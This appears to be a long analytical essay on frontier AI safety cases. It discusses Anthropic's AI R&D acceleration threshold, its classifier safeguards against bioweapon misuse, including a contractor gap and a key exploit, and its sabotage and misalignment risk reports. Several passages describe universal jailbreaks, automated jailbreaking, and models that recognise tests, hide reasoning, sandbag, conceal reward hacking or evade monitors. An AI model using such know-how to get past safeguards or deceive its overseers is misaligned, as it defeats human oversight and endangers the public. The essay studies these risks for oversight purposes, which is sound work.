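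Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this figure more likely too high than too low. Anthropic also wrote that it seemed "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

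METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November, nearly four months after the date the Risk Report covered. As in May, METR accepted the company's judgment of the risk, agreeing that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but questioned a step that led to it. METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold", by which it apparently meant the doubling of progress.

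In the second document it published that day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range around that estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and adds that METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

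Anthropic judged in February that progress had been steady, but if METR is right, the faster pace had begun about four months earlier. A few months of data can't separate a new trend from noise, so a careful developer can honestly report no acceleration while one is under way.

Outsiders would have struggled to correct the mistake. As Mowshowitz points out, someone who looked only at public models could conclude that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The acceleration becomes clear only when models that Anthropic had kept internal are included. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes one of these, which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and which the company did not plan to release.

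Cotra, who had not worked on METR's assessment or seen the redacted parts, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. That conclusion is open to dispute. METR's headline estimate concerned well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to AI capabilities as a whole, and staff had said in February that the model fell short on ambiguous tasks. The range of 1.3 to 3 also includes many values below two.

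With uncertainty that wide, whether the threshold counts as met depends mostly on who has the burden of proof. Anthropic's May 2025 policy required it to treat a model as above a threshold unless it could make a compelling case that the model was below. On METR's evidence, nobody could have made that case in autumn 2026. Under the current policy, Anthropic considers this threshold met "if we determine" that progress has dramatically accelerated, so an unclear result leaves the company below it. This change in the burden of proof seems to matter more than any change to the threshold's definition.

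Anthropic still went on to determine that it had met the threshold. Early in November, it wrote in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in an amended filing on 10 November it stated that it had. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on anything it had observed in current models.

The policy allows Anthropic to act on a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed, and a developer that wants time to prepare should act on expectations. But an observed doubling would have raised the questions of when it began and whether Anthropic had been wrong to say "not yet" in August, while an expected doubling doesn't call the August statement into question.

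It also leaves unclear which models the finding applies to. Anthropic's policy requires external review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that the company concludes has crossed this threshold. If the finding is based on models Anthropic has not yet built, the company could argue that none of its existing models is highly capable.

### Acting without an answer

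A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by applying safeguards before it knows whether a model has reached the threshold. Anthropic did so in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse, though it had not determined that the model needed them. It called the step "precautionary and provisional" and said that, unlike with earlier models, it could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that in internal tests the model had been better than its predecessors at advising novices on making biological weapons.

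The earlier figures show how confident a developer should be that a model is below the threshold before releasing it without safeguards. Suppose again that, without safeguards, a model above the threshold would create a 2 percent yearly chance of a catastrophic attack and a model below it would create none, and that the developer tolerates a 0.1 percent chance. If there is a 20 percent chance that the model is above the threshold, releasing it without safeguards carries a risk of 0.2 × 2 percent, or 0.4 percent, four times the limit. The risk falls within the limit only if that 20 percent chance drops to 5 percent or less. An inability argument therefore has to establish at least 95 percent confidence that the model is below the threshold, and a survey whose lowest answer is "below 50 percent" can't provide that.

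Precaution worked in May 2025 partly because the safeguards were nearly ready and Anthropic could still sell the model with them in place. OpenAI similarly treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity without definitive evidence, and its August 2026 finding that Astra had reached the Critical level also rested on preliminary evidence. Precaution is harder for automated research because, at that threshold, Anthropic recommends protection against teams backed by the most capable states and against the company's own executives. No company can put that in place in the week before a release. Anthropic was able to write a report on the risk of sabotage for Claude Opus 4.6 without first settling whether the policy required one.

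A developer that has taken precautions at one threshold still needs inability arguments to show that the model is below the next one. The safeguards at that higher threshold are more expensive, and the developer has less experience with the tests for it.

### The cost of saying yes

A developer that declares a threshold crossed may have to delay a product, restrict its customers or spend heavily on security, and it can avoid all of this for the time being by concluding that the threshold has not been reached. This incentive can affect the outcome even when everyone is honest. When the evidence is ambiguous, people have to make a series of small decisions about which test to trust, whom to ask again and how to round a number, and they know which conclusion would lead to delays, restrictions or spending.

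Anthropic's record fits that worry fairly well. After the model passed the 0.6 line, the company turned to a survey, then went back to the five respondents who gave inconvenient answers. It described an estimate just short of two as "not yet" two, and it twice resolved doubts about the threshold's meaning in favour of the reading that was harder to meet. Each decision has a reasonable defence, but if the consequences of reaching the threshold had not influenced them, some should have gone the other way.

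The record also contains evidence against a cynical reading. Anthropic itself published the score of 0.613 and the five answers. It showed METR the private estimates that made its public wording look too confident, and METR agreed both times that the risk was low. In November, the company declared the threshold met, although it could have continued to call its estimate uncertain.

By then, however, declaring the threshold crossed had relatively few consequences for Anthropic. Under the current policy, crossing it can trigger external review and brings in an industry recommendation that Anthropic does not promise to meet. If the company lacks a strong argument, it is committed to delaying development only if it is clearly ahead of its competitors. A company that is selling shares also has reasons to declare a crossing, because securities law penalises misleading investors and some investors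 may welcome AI that speeds up AI research. The November determination is therefore weak evidence of whether Anthropic would declare a threshold crossed if that meant stopping work.

Lighter consequences encourage honest declarations but also reduce what a declaration achieves. Anthropic's policy suggests one way to ease this conflict, which is to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger less demanding safeguards, so that no single declaration is so burdensome. A company could also decide in advance how to treat uncertainty, for example by promising to act once the top of its estimated range passes two, even if the middle does not. Under that rule, the difference between a best estimate of 1.97 and 2 would not have mattered in August.

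## Arguing that safeguards against misuse are adequate

Once a model can help people make weapons, or its developer can no longer show that the model can't, the developer has to argue that its safeguards are adequate. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind calls this argument a control safety case and says it should show that the risk of misuse is tolerably low. The most published material is on chemical and biological weapons, because Anthropic has published its reasoning about them three times, in a safeguards report in May 2025 and in its Risk Reports of February and August 2026. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed that its main safeguard had not run for one large group of users for about eleven months.

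### From the attackers to the remaining risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), another paper led by Joshua Clymer, sketches an argument that a model with safeguards does not raise the risk of a hypothetical large-scale harm above a set limit. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) presents the paper as a way to make tests of safeguards useful for decisions. AISI had already proposed a step-by-step plan for running such tests in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. If testers needed 50 hours to get past a filter, for example, the developer would still have to connect that result to the chance of an attack before deciding whether to release the model.

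Here is how an argument for a biological weapons threshold might do that, with invented numbers and the same limit as before, a 0.1 percent chance of a catastrophic attack each year:

1. Attackers: ten groups a year, each with basic scientific training, try to make a biological weapon.
2. Uplift, meaning what the model adds to their chances: almost none would succeed alone, but with an unprotected model each group has a 0.2 percent chance. The inherent risk is therefore about 2 percent a year.
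3. Safeguards: filters, monitoring, customer vetting and secure weights block every route to the model's help.
4. Tests: skilled testers need about 50 hours to get past the filters, and the answers they then get contain half of the useful detail.
5. Response: the developer can notice and fix a new jailbreak before a group finishes its work.
6. Remaining risk: nine of the ten groups give up or lose access, and the tenth has half its former chance of success. That leaves 0.1 percent a year, which just meets the limit.

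The argument depends heavily on the nine groups in line 6, and no test can measure that number. Testers can record how many hours a jailbreak takes, but they can only guess how many terrorists would spend those hours. If three groups persist instead of one, the risk is 0.3 percent, three times the limit. Halving the detail may not halve the chance of success either, because the missing half could contain the one step that a novice can't work out, or it could be in any textbook.

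Line 5 also commits the developer to a forecast, so showing that the risk is acceptable on release day is not enough. The example safety case gives the developer one month to react, an arbitrary placeholder for however long a developer conservatively expects to need. A developer that takes a month to notice a growing risk and change its deployment has to act at least a month before the risk would reach the limit.

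### Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) accompanied the stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3, that the company applied to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. The report gives no figure for the risk because Anthropic did not think anyone could quantify it from solid real-world statistics.

Anthropic's policy required the company to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic took this to mean that it should identify the most likely paths by which AI could help individuals obtain and use these weapons, and put significant obstacles along them. It considered stricter interpretations, such as guarding against every path or stopping every attempt, but rejected them because the burdens would be out of proportion to the benefits.

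A "significant obstacle" is about as hard to measure as a "sufficiently minimized" risk. But Anthropic also had the more concrete goal of making "universal" jailbreaks, which work for most questions in a subject, much harder to develop or obtain. Almost anyone could find and use one when Anthropic wrote the commitment, and outsiders can test whether that has changed as much as it intended.

Anthropic expected attackers to have basic training in science or engineering. After consulting Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and an expert workshop, it concluded that such people would need weeks or months of help and would have to ask dozens of questions. A jailbreak that extracts only one answer would be of little use to them, so Anthropic concentrated on jailbreaks that work across many questions (universal jailbreaks) and leave the answers accurate and detailed.

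Anthropic acknowledged that a novice might get a good plan in one short exchange and then carry it out without the model. It provisionally left such threats out of its main analysis, though it expected the safeguards to reduce them too. Mowshowitz objects that an attacker may be stuck on only one or two problems, which the model could solve in a single conversation. This objection seems stronger for trained scientists than for the novices Anthropic had in mind, who would presumably get stuck repeatedly.

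Several safeguards stood in the attackers' way:

- Classifiers read questions and answers as they passed through and blocked dangerous ones.
- Slower, more powerful classifiers searched for jailbreaks afterwards.
- Staff vetted customers who had a legitimate need for a model without the blocking classifiers.
- Outside firms watched public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen credentials.
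- A bounty programme paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic could often fix a weakness in one to ten days by adjusting classifiers, but a fundamental flaw might take weeks or months. If attackers need two months of advice and Anthropic fixes a jailbreak within ten days, most of them will lose access long before they finish. But the ten days begin only when Anthropic learns of the jailbreak, so a group that finds its own and keeps it secret can continue until monitoring detects it.

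Anthropic considered that secret jailbreaks, abuse of the exemptions for trusted customers, and theft of the weights were each unlikely to lead to an attack. It admitted that its protection was weaker against attackers who needed only a little help or took an unexpected approach to making a weapon.

### How testers fared against the classifiers

The main evidence came from a public challenge in which Anthropic invited red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, with an average of 50. Even after getting seven answers, they needed at least another three hours to get the last.

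Fifty hours is little more than a working week, which a group planning for months could easily spare. But the participants were skilled, and they had an automatic grader that real attackers would lack. It scored their answers, and they needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback for one question. A novice without a grader would struggle to tell a correct answer from a confident mistake. The challenge therefore supports the claim that beginners would have difficulty, but it is weaker evidence about a group with one talented jailbreaker and one chemist.

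Anthropic also argued that jailbreaks make the answers worse. It scored answers by how many expected details they contained. Across the eight questions, jailbroken answers averaged about 70 percent of the score of answers from a model with no safeguards, though on one question they scored slightly higher. Anthropic pointed out that participants moved on as soon as they reached the pass mark, which probably explains much of the difference. A determined attacker could have kept going, so 30 percent is probably an overestimate of the loss in quality.

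The most serious limitation was that people had attacked a different system from the one Anthropic released. The released classifiers were smaller, and Anthropic wanted them to block fewer harmless requests, so they might have been easier to defeat. Tests closer to release found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic said it had effective remedies for all of them.

Government testers have since provided more independent evidence. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request, but it also found that vulnerabilities remained. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says the company gave testers from both agencies direct access to the classifiers' scores, which helped them refine their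 attacks. If testers with that much help fail to find a jailbreak, that is stronger evidence that the safeguards work than a failure by members of the public. Mowshowitz concludes from the August 2026 Risk Report that AISI was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods. If so, a period in which the bounty programme turned up few or no new jailbreaks was not good evidence that the classifiers were working.

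In October 2026, Anthropic reported that an automated system had outperformed the human participants in bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. On the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

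This helps the defence, since Anthropic can now find weaknesses in two days and repeat the search whenever it changes a classifier. But it also undermines the evidence in the 2025 argument, which measured obstacles in hours of skilled human work. Those hours mean much less if software can do the work. An attacker with a comparable tool would face a far lower barrier than the four people who spent 50 hours on the challenge. It is hard to judge how soon attackers will have one, because the short announcement doesn't specify how far the system relied on inside knowledge or how much dangerous detail it extracted. Anthropic says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

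Stricter classifiers can also hinder legitimate research. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. A less capable model, Opus 5, answers instead on subjects with both peaceful and dangerous uses, such as virology and toxicology, so professional biologists can't yet use Fable 5 for their research. Anthropic plans to give trusted biologists fuller access, which is sensible, but for each exempted user the safety argument depends on vetting instead of classifiers.

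### Eleven months without classifiers

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report considered the risk that individuals and small groups with limited resources would use its models to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and rated it "very low but not negligible". For its most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, the reasoning was much the same as in May 2025: the classifiers had withstood enough testing, the company fixed the jailbreaks it found, and staff vetted anyone exempt from the classifiers. Claude Sonnet 4 had only basic protections, mainly training to refuse harmful requests, but it was noticeably weaker at biology and chemistry.

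The argument assumed that everyone outside the company who used the protected models either went through the classifiers or had passed Anthropic's vetting. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that this was false. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the details.

Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on any traffic from contractors on its human feedback platforms, who talk to models and rate the answers. This gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with the new safeguards, until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

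A flag meant only for internal use had switched off the classifiers. It also disabled logging, so none of the traffic reached the systems that should have reviewed it. Anthropic had presented blocking and later monitoring as separate layers of defence, but on these platforms a single mistake disabled both. Finding a dangerous conversation afterwards would have required going back to the raw transcripts.

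Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the poorly resourced attackers in Anthropic's threat model. Anthropic acknowledged that such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors before April 2026.

To find out whether anyone had misused the access, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message people had sent. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms, accounted for 757. Of the other 440, 378 came from exercises in which contractors deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 chosen at random from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the lapse was very unlikely to have raised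 real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

That conclusion is probably right, but the review was weakest for the people hired to ask dangerous questions, among whom an attacker would have been hardest to notice. An attacker's transcripts would have looked like everyone else's in that group, and staff read only 30 of the group's roughly 378. If five of the 378 had come from an attacker, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about two times in three. The review also depended on Sonnet 5 recognising dangerous messages.

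The lapse still led Anthropic to change its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", and it gives the same rating for July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* calls this a quiet retroactive downgrade, though Anthropic did explain that the February report had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk.

Anthropic raised its risk rating even though its review found no harm, because discovering an eleven-month gap gave it reason to doubt its ability to notice mistakes. It said there was now an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The discovery was also a good reason to raise its estimate of the chance that the safeguards do nothing. As an earlier calculation showed, even a 5 percent chance of this can nearly double the risk.

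Another failure on the same platforms supports that view. In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models and used it for things outside their assigned work. The Next Web reports that the route was open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, which is impressive, but that time doesn't include the weeks before anyone told the company.

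### Coverage and effectiveness

Classifier tests measure how well the classifiers work on the conversations they see. A safety case also has to show how many conversations they see. Suppose that safeguards cover a share *c* of a model's use, and that they stop a share *e* of the attempts at misuse there. If a successful attempt is equally harmful wherever it occurs, the fraction of the inherent risk that remains is:

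remaining fraction = 1 − *ce*

If both shares are 99 percent, the remaining fraction is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or about 2 percent. An inherent risk of 2 percent a year then falls to about 0.04 percent, which is within the 0.1 percent limit.

But this holds only if attackers are spread across the model's use in the same way as everyone else. If they look for the uncovered 1 percent, what matters is the share of attackers who find it. Call that share *a*. The safeguards then stop a fraction (1 − *a*)*e* of all attempts, and the remaining fraction is 1 − (1 − *a*)*e*. The classifiers below are equally good in every row, and they still cover 99 percent of use:

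| Share of attackers who use the gap | Fraction of inherent risk remaining | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.04% |
| 5% | 6% | 0.12% |
| 20% | 21% | 0.42% |
| 100% | 100% | 2% |

The developer exceeds its risk limit once about 4 percent of attackers use a gap where the classifiers don't run. Improving the classifiers barely helps. If 20 percent of attackers use the gap, the yearly risk is 0.4 percent even when the classifiers stop every attempt they check. After a certain point, a day spent looking for such gaps reduces risk more than another month spent improving the classifiers.

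The contractors' gap was probably closer to the top of the table than the bottom, because nobody outside Anthropic seems to have known about it, and attackers can't seek out a gap they don't suspect. But a contractor who asked a forbidden question would have discovered it by accident and could have told others. Mowshowitz says there would be a good chance that anyone who claimed to have beaten the classifiers had gone around them rather than used a jailbreak.

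A developer can test coverage much more easily than effectiveness. It can list every route people use to reach the model, including those for contractors, staff, testers and exempt customers, and regularly send each one a harmless test message that the classifiers should block. If the message isn't blocked, the classifiers aren't running on that route. Such a test would probably have exposed the contractors' gap in its first week.

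Writing the premise down would have helped only if someone had then checked it. The long argument Anthropic wrote in February still left out the platforms. An outside reader could have asked whether the list of routes was complete, but would have needed inside knowledge to identify the missing route as the company's own paid workforce. Those workers are easy to overlook because a company tends to think of them as part of its testing process.

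### New kinds of weapons

Anthropic treats new kinds of chemical and biological weapons separately, because they could do far more damage than Covid-19 and because even well-resourced teams might need a model's help to make them. In February, it rated this risk "low", with "substantial uncertainty". It argued mainly that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced teams with such weapons, and could not give novices enough help to make them. The only current measure it listed against this threat was continued monitoring of the model's abilities.

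That argument became harder to make within months. In May 2026, Anthropic changed the threshold from models that could "significantly help" such attackers to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. It said the new version would better track the threat it was worried about. According to The Next Web, the August report concluded that Anthropic's models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold.

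Under the old wording, the company would have found it very hard to argue that its models were still below the threshold. There is a reasonable case for the new wording, since a model can save an expert a lot of time without enabling anything the expert could not already do. Mowshowitz accepts that the main danger is a model substituting for experts, but worries about ignoring other ways a model might help. Even if the new wording is justified, the timing of the change is uncomfortable. Anthropic's safety roadmap, last updated in October, still uses "significantly help" for the point at which the company will extend its protections to more uses. The company could therefore be below the threshold in its policy but at or near the one in its roadmap.

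The August report also contains rare numerical estimates, which Mowshowitz sets out. Anthropic put the chance that a given group or state attempts such a weapon at 1 to 10 percent, and the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10 percent. If one succeeds, it put the chance of deliberate or accidental release at 5 to 20 percent per decade. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each potential attacker. Anthropic's overall range was ten times higher, at about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, so it seems to assume about ten potential attackers.

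The top of that range is about 0.2 percent a year, for a disaster that Anthropic expects to be at least ten times as damaging as Covid-19. Mowshowitz thinks this is too low, because large states have often attempted such programmes, accidental releases have happened before, and the chance of success should rise as models improve. The last point matters most for a safety case. If AI doubled the chance that an attempt succeeds, the top estimate would rise from 0.2 to 0.4 percent a year, and AI would account for the extra 0.2 percentage points. The range is too wide to show that this contribution is small, since its ends differ by a factor of 400, but readers can see which of the three guesses to dispute.

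Anthropic now also has some evidence about who tries to misuse its models. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reported in September that the company had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The biological case is evidence that the company can detect and respond to suspicious use. But it involved scientists, and Anthropic designed its 2025 safeguards mainly around novices who would need dozens of answers over several weeks. A scientist may need only a few answers, and Anthropic had said its protection was weaker in that situation.

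## Arguing that a misaligned model will not cause a catastrophe

Evidence is harder to trust in an argument about misalignment than in one about misuse, where the danger comes from people and the developer tests the safeguards between them and the model. A misaligned model is itself the danger, and it may recognise a test and behave well only until the test ends. The model may also help to produce the evidence, since developers now use their models to write code, search records and check other models' work. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report includes a section in which Anthropic had Claude review the company's assessment of the risk from Claude.

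Passing a test is much weaker evidence that a model is safe if dangerous models can recognise the test, and the developer cannot tell from the pass alone whether they can. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model has a 10 percent chance of having dangerous aims, and that a test exposes 90 percent of the models that have them. A model that passes then has about a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. If dangerous models instead recognise the test 80 percent of the time and behave well whenever they do, the test exposes only 18 percent of them, and a model that passes still has about an 8 percent chance of being dangerous.

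### From three sketches to a trial run

Anthropic's 2025 policy required an affirmative case on misalignment once a model could automate a junior researcher's work, but no developer had ever written one. In November 2024, Anthropic had published three sketches of how such a case might be made for a model capable of sabotage. In one, researchers would use interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to show that the model was not reasoning deceptively. Another was a control argument, which relied on monitoring and restrictions to stop any sabotage. The third argued that the training process had given the model no incentive to learn sabotage.

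All three were hypothetical. A year later, the company assessed a real model, Claude Opus 4, which had not reached the threshold. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, explain that they wanted practice before the policy required them to produce a safety case. They called the document a "risk report" rather than a "safety case" because it described the existing level of risk and did not argue that the risk met a level fixed in advance.

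That label is accurate, but it means the exercise cannot fail in the way a safety case does when the risk is too high. If Bowman and colleagues had found a higher risk, they would have reported a higher rating, and the exercise did not specify the rating at which Anthropic should stop using the model.

Anthropic (2025) defined sabotage risk as the risk of misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It rated this risk "very low, but not completely negligible", mostly on the strength of three claims about Opus 4:

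1. It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one interaction to the next.

The company then considered nine pathways to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors or interfering with safety research. It found the three claims most reassuring for pathways that need long, careful execution and less reassuring for harm from a single action.

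The best evidence concerned Opus 4's inability to hide what it was doing. In a test called SHADE-Arena, a model must complete an ordinary task and a secret harmful one without a monitor noticing the harmful one. When Opus 4 reasoned in writing before acting, it could not avoid mentioning the secret task. In another test, it had to do machine learning research badly on purpose. Its work was generally either adequate or so plainly sabotaged that the monitor would catch it often enough. Anthropic admitted that it wasn't confident it had gotten the model's best performance on these tests.

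Although the pilot was about misalignment, it was largely an inability argument, which would stop holding once models became capable enough. Anthropic wrote that relatively near-future models might be able to deliberately subvert many of its assessments, and it had already seen warning signs in how Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 reacted to tests.

### What METR accepted and disputed

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4 was very low and that this finding extended to Opus 4.1. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. After METR and Anthropic revised their documents, 3 significant and 9 minor issues remained, none of which METR thought serious enough to overturn the conclusion.

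The most important disagreement was about written reasoning. METR mostly accepted that Opus 4 could not carry out a complicated secret plan without revealing it in its written reasoning. But the model might not need written reasoning to have a bad motive or to notice that it was being tested, which METR called "instinctual" reasoning. A monitor that reads everything the model writes could therefore correctly report that there was no plan and still miss a bad motive.

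This also weakened Anthropic's evidence about the model's goals, which relied heavily on an alignment assessment, a set of tests and audits that look for misaligned behaviour. A good result is less reassuring if a model can learn to recognise tests without writing down that it has done so. METR thought Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule this out.

METR's remaining significant objection was that Anthropic had judged some sabotage pathways too complex for Opus 4 without explaining how it measured their complexity. How hard it is to poison training data depends on the company's precautions, and a fairly weak model might manage it if the company took none.

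One of the minor issues was about reward hacking, in which a model cheats on its training tasks to get a better score. Anthropic had penalised the cheating it caught, which could lead a model to cheat less or to hide it better, and METR did not think the company's evidence was enough to distinguish the two. METR was also unimpressed by trials in which auditors had found flaws that researchers had planted in a model. The planted flaws were broad and easy to trigger, so the trials provided little evidence about whether auditors could find rare or subtle ones.

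The review also found a mistaken premise. METR asked whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, because a model that is penalised for writing down harmful thoughts may only learn to leave them out. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. It has since moved away from this kind of training, aiming to rely more on what models write when they reason.

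The company believed something convenient about its own training process until an outsider asked a second question, though nobody seems to have misled anyone. Reviewers who see only the finished argument have fewer chances to correct such beliefs. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes METR's review of the August 2026 argument as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal version of the report.

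METR agreed in 2025 partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities and similar earlier models had caused no catastrophe. These facts had little to do with the disputed tests. As models improve, the limits disappear, and experience with weaker models becomes a poorer guide.

### When the model is no longer weak

By February 2026, Anthropic could no longer rely as heavily on a model's unreliability. Its Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6 instead argued that the company had prior grounds to expect that the model was not dangerously misaligned, that its alignment assessment had found nothing to overturn that expectation, and that the model could not have undermined the assessment. This argument depends on a much narrower inability. The model may be good at long tasks, provided it is bad at deceiving the people and systems that examine it.

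METR (2026) also reviewed this report, drawing on the system card, outside research and non-public material from Anthropic. It added its own measurements of how long a task the model could complete and preliminary results from several unreleased tests. The independent tests are valuable because they don't depend on the developer's choice of what to look for, although a model that recognises tests might recognise METR's as well.

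In April, Anthropic applied similar reasoning to Claude Mythos Preview and reached the firm conclusion that the model had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. That conclusion depends on how reliably the assessment would have found such tendencies. A critique published by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, challenges Anthropic's argument that its assessment would probably have caught a coherently misaligned model. The critique adds that current assessments aren't critical, because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

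That last remark is reassuring about Mythos Preview, but it is a problem for the argument. If a model would be safe enough even without the assessment, a long period without disaster is no evidence that the assessment works.

### The eight claims of August 2026

Anthropic set out its argument most fully in August 2026, for Claude Mythos 5 and an internal "Model 2" that was slightly more capable overall. A commentary on the forum LessWrong, *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, reconstructs the argument claim by claim.

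Anthropic begins by dividing misalignment into three types. Some is known, because people have already seen it. Some may be unknown and pervasive, so that it affects a model's behaviour across a wide range of situations. And some may be unknown and context-dependent, appearing only in particular situations. For each type, the reasoning amounts to a product:

risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would tend to do × chance that safeguards fail to stop it

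The risk is low if any one factor is small enough. The eight claims fit together like this, with Anthropic's own ratings:

- Conclusion: the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models is low.
  - Known misalignment
    - The expected harm from it is low (Claim 2).
    - Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe (Claim 5).
  - Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment
    - It is very unlikely to exist (Claim 3).
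    - Safeguards are *somewhat likely* to prevent a catastrophe (Claim 6).
  - Unknown, severe and context-dependent misalignment
    - The expected harm from it is low (Claim 4).
    - Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe (Claim 5).
  - Risks outside these three types
    - The company has considered the pathways that matter (Claim 7).
    - The risk from misalignment that someone engineers deliberately is low (Claim 8).
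  - Support for most of the above: the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (Claim 1).

Covert capabilities are abilities that let a model intentionally undermine the oversight people use to evaluate and restrain it. The claim that models lack them does not set any factor in the product, but the LessWrong commentary rightly calls it the most important of the eight claims, because much of the remaining evidence is that Anthropic looked for signs of misalignment and found none. That is good evidence only if a misaligned model would have left signs that Anthropic could detect.

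The conclusion depends next on the claim that pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to exist. Anthropic apparently offers no reassurance about how much harm such misalignment would do, and it is only somewhat confident in the safeguards against it. If a model did have bad aims across most situations, not much else in the argument would keep the risk low. Anthropic gives four reasons to think that the covered models don't:

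| Reason | How unlikely it makes pervasive misalignment |
|---|---|
| Earlier models had similar training, and nobody has found severe pervasive misalignment in them | "Unlikely" |
| When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the results were not subtle, and ordinary training should not produce them | "Somewhat unlikely" |
| Training would probably not produce a model that misbehaves in use without having shown signs of it during training | "Somewhat unlikely" |
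| The alignment assessment gave misalignment many chances to show itself | "Unlikely" |

None of these lines of evidence alone supports "very unlikely", so Anthropic must combine them, which is legitimate if they can fail separately. Suppose that each would miss a misaligned model 30 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, all four would miss it less than 1 percent of the time. But a model that is good at concealment might have passed through training without visible signs and then passed the assessment for the same reason. In the worst case, all four fail together, and the chance of missing the model is still 30 percent. The argument from earlier models explicitly depends on the assumption that Anthropic would have noticed severe misalignment in them. The conclusion therefore depends far more on the claim about covert capabilities than that claim's place at the bottom of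 the tree suggests.

For context-dependent misalignment, Anthropic gives weaker versions of the same reasons, because rare misbehaviour is harder to find. It adds that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe along any of the pathways, and that current models are not capable enough. The commentary describes this as more a heuristic than an argument. It is also what remains of the pilot's claim that the model was unreliable at complex tasks, and it will presumably weaken in the same way.

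A separate argument covers the safeguards and serves the same purpose as the 2024 control sketch. For harm that the company could still reverse, the argument is that a model trying to cause harm would probably make more than one attempt, that monitoring would cover many of these attempts, that someone would detect at least one, and that the company would then act. Repeated attempts make detection much more likely. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of being detected, the company has an 88 percent chance of catching at least one of twenty.

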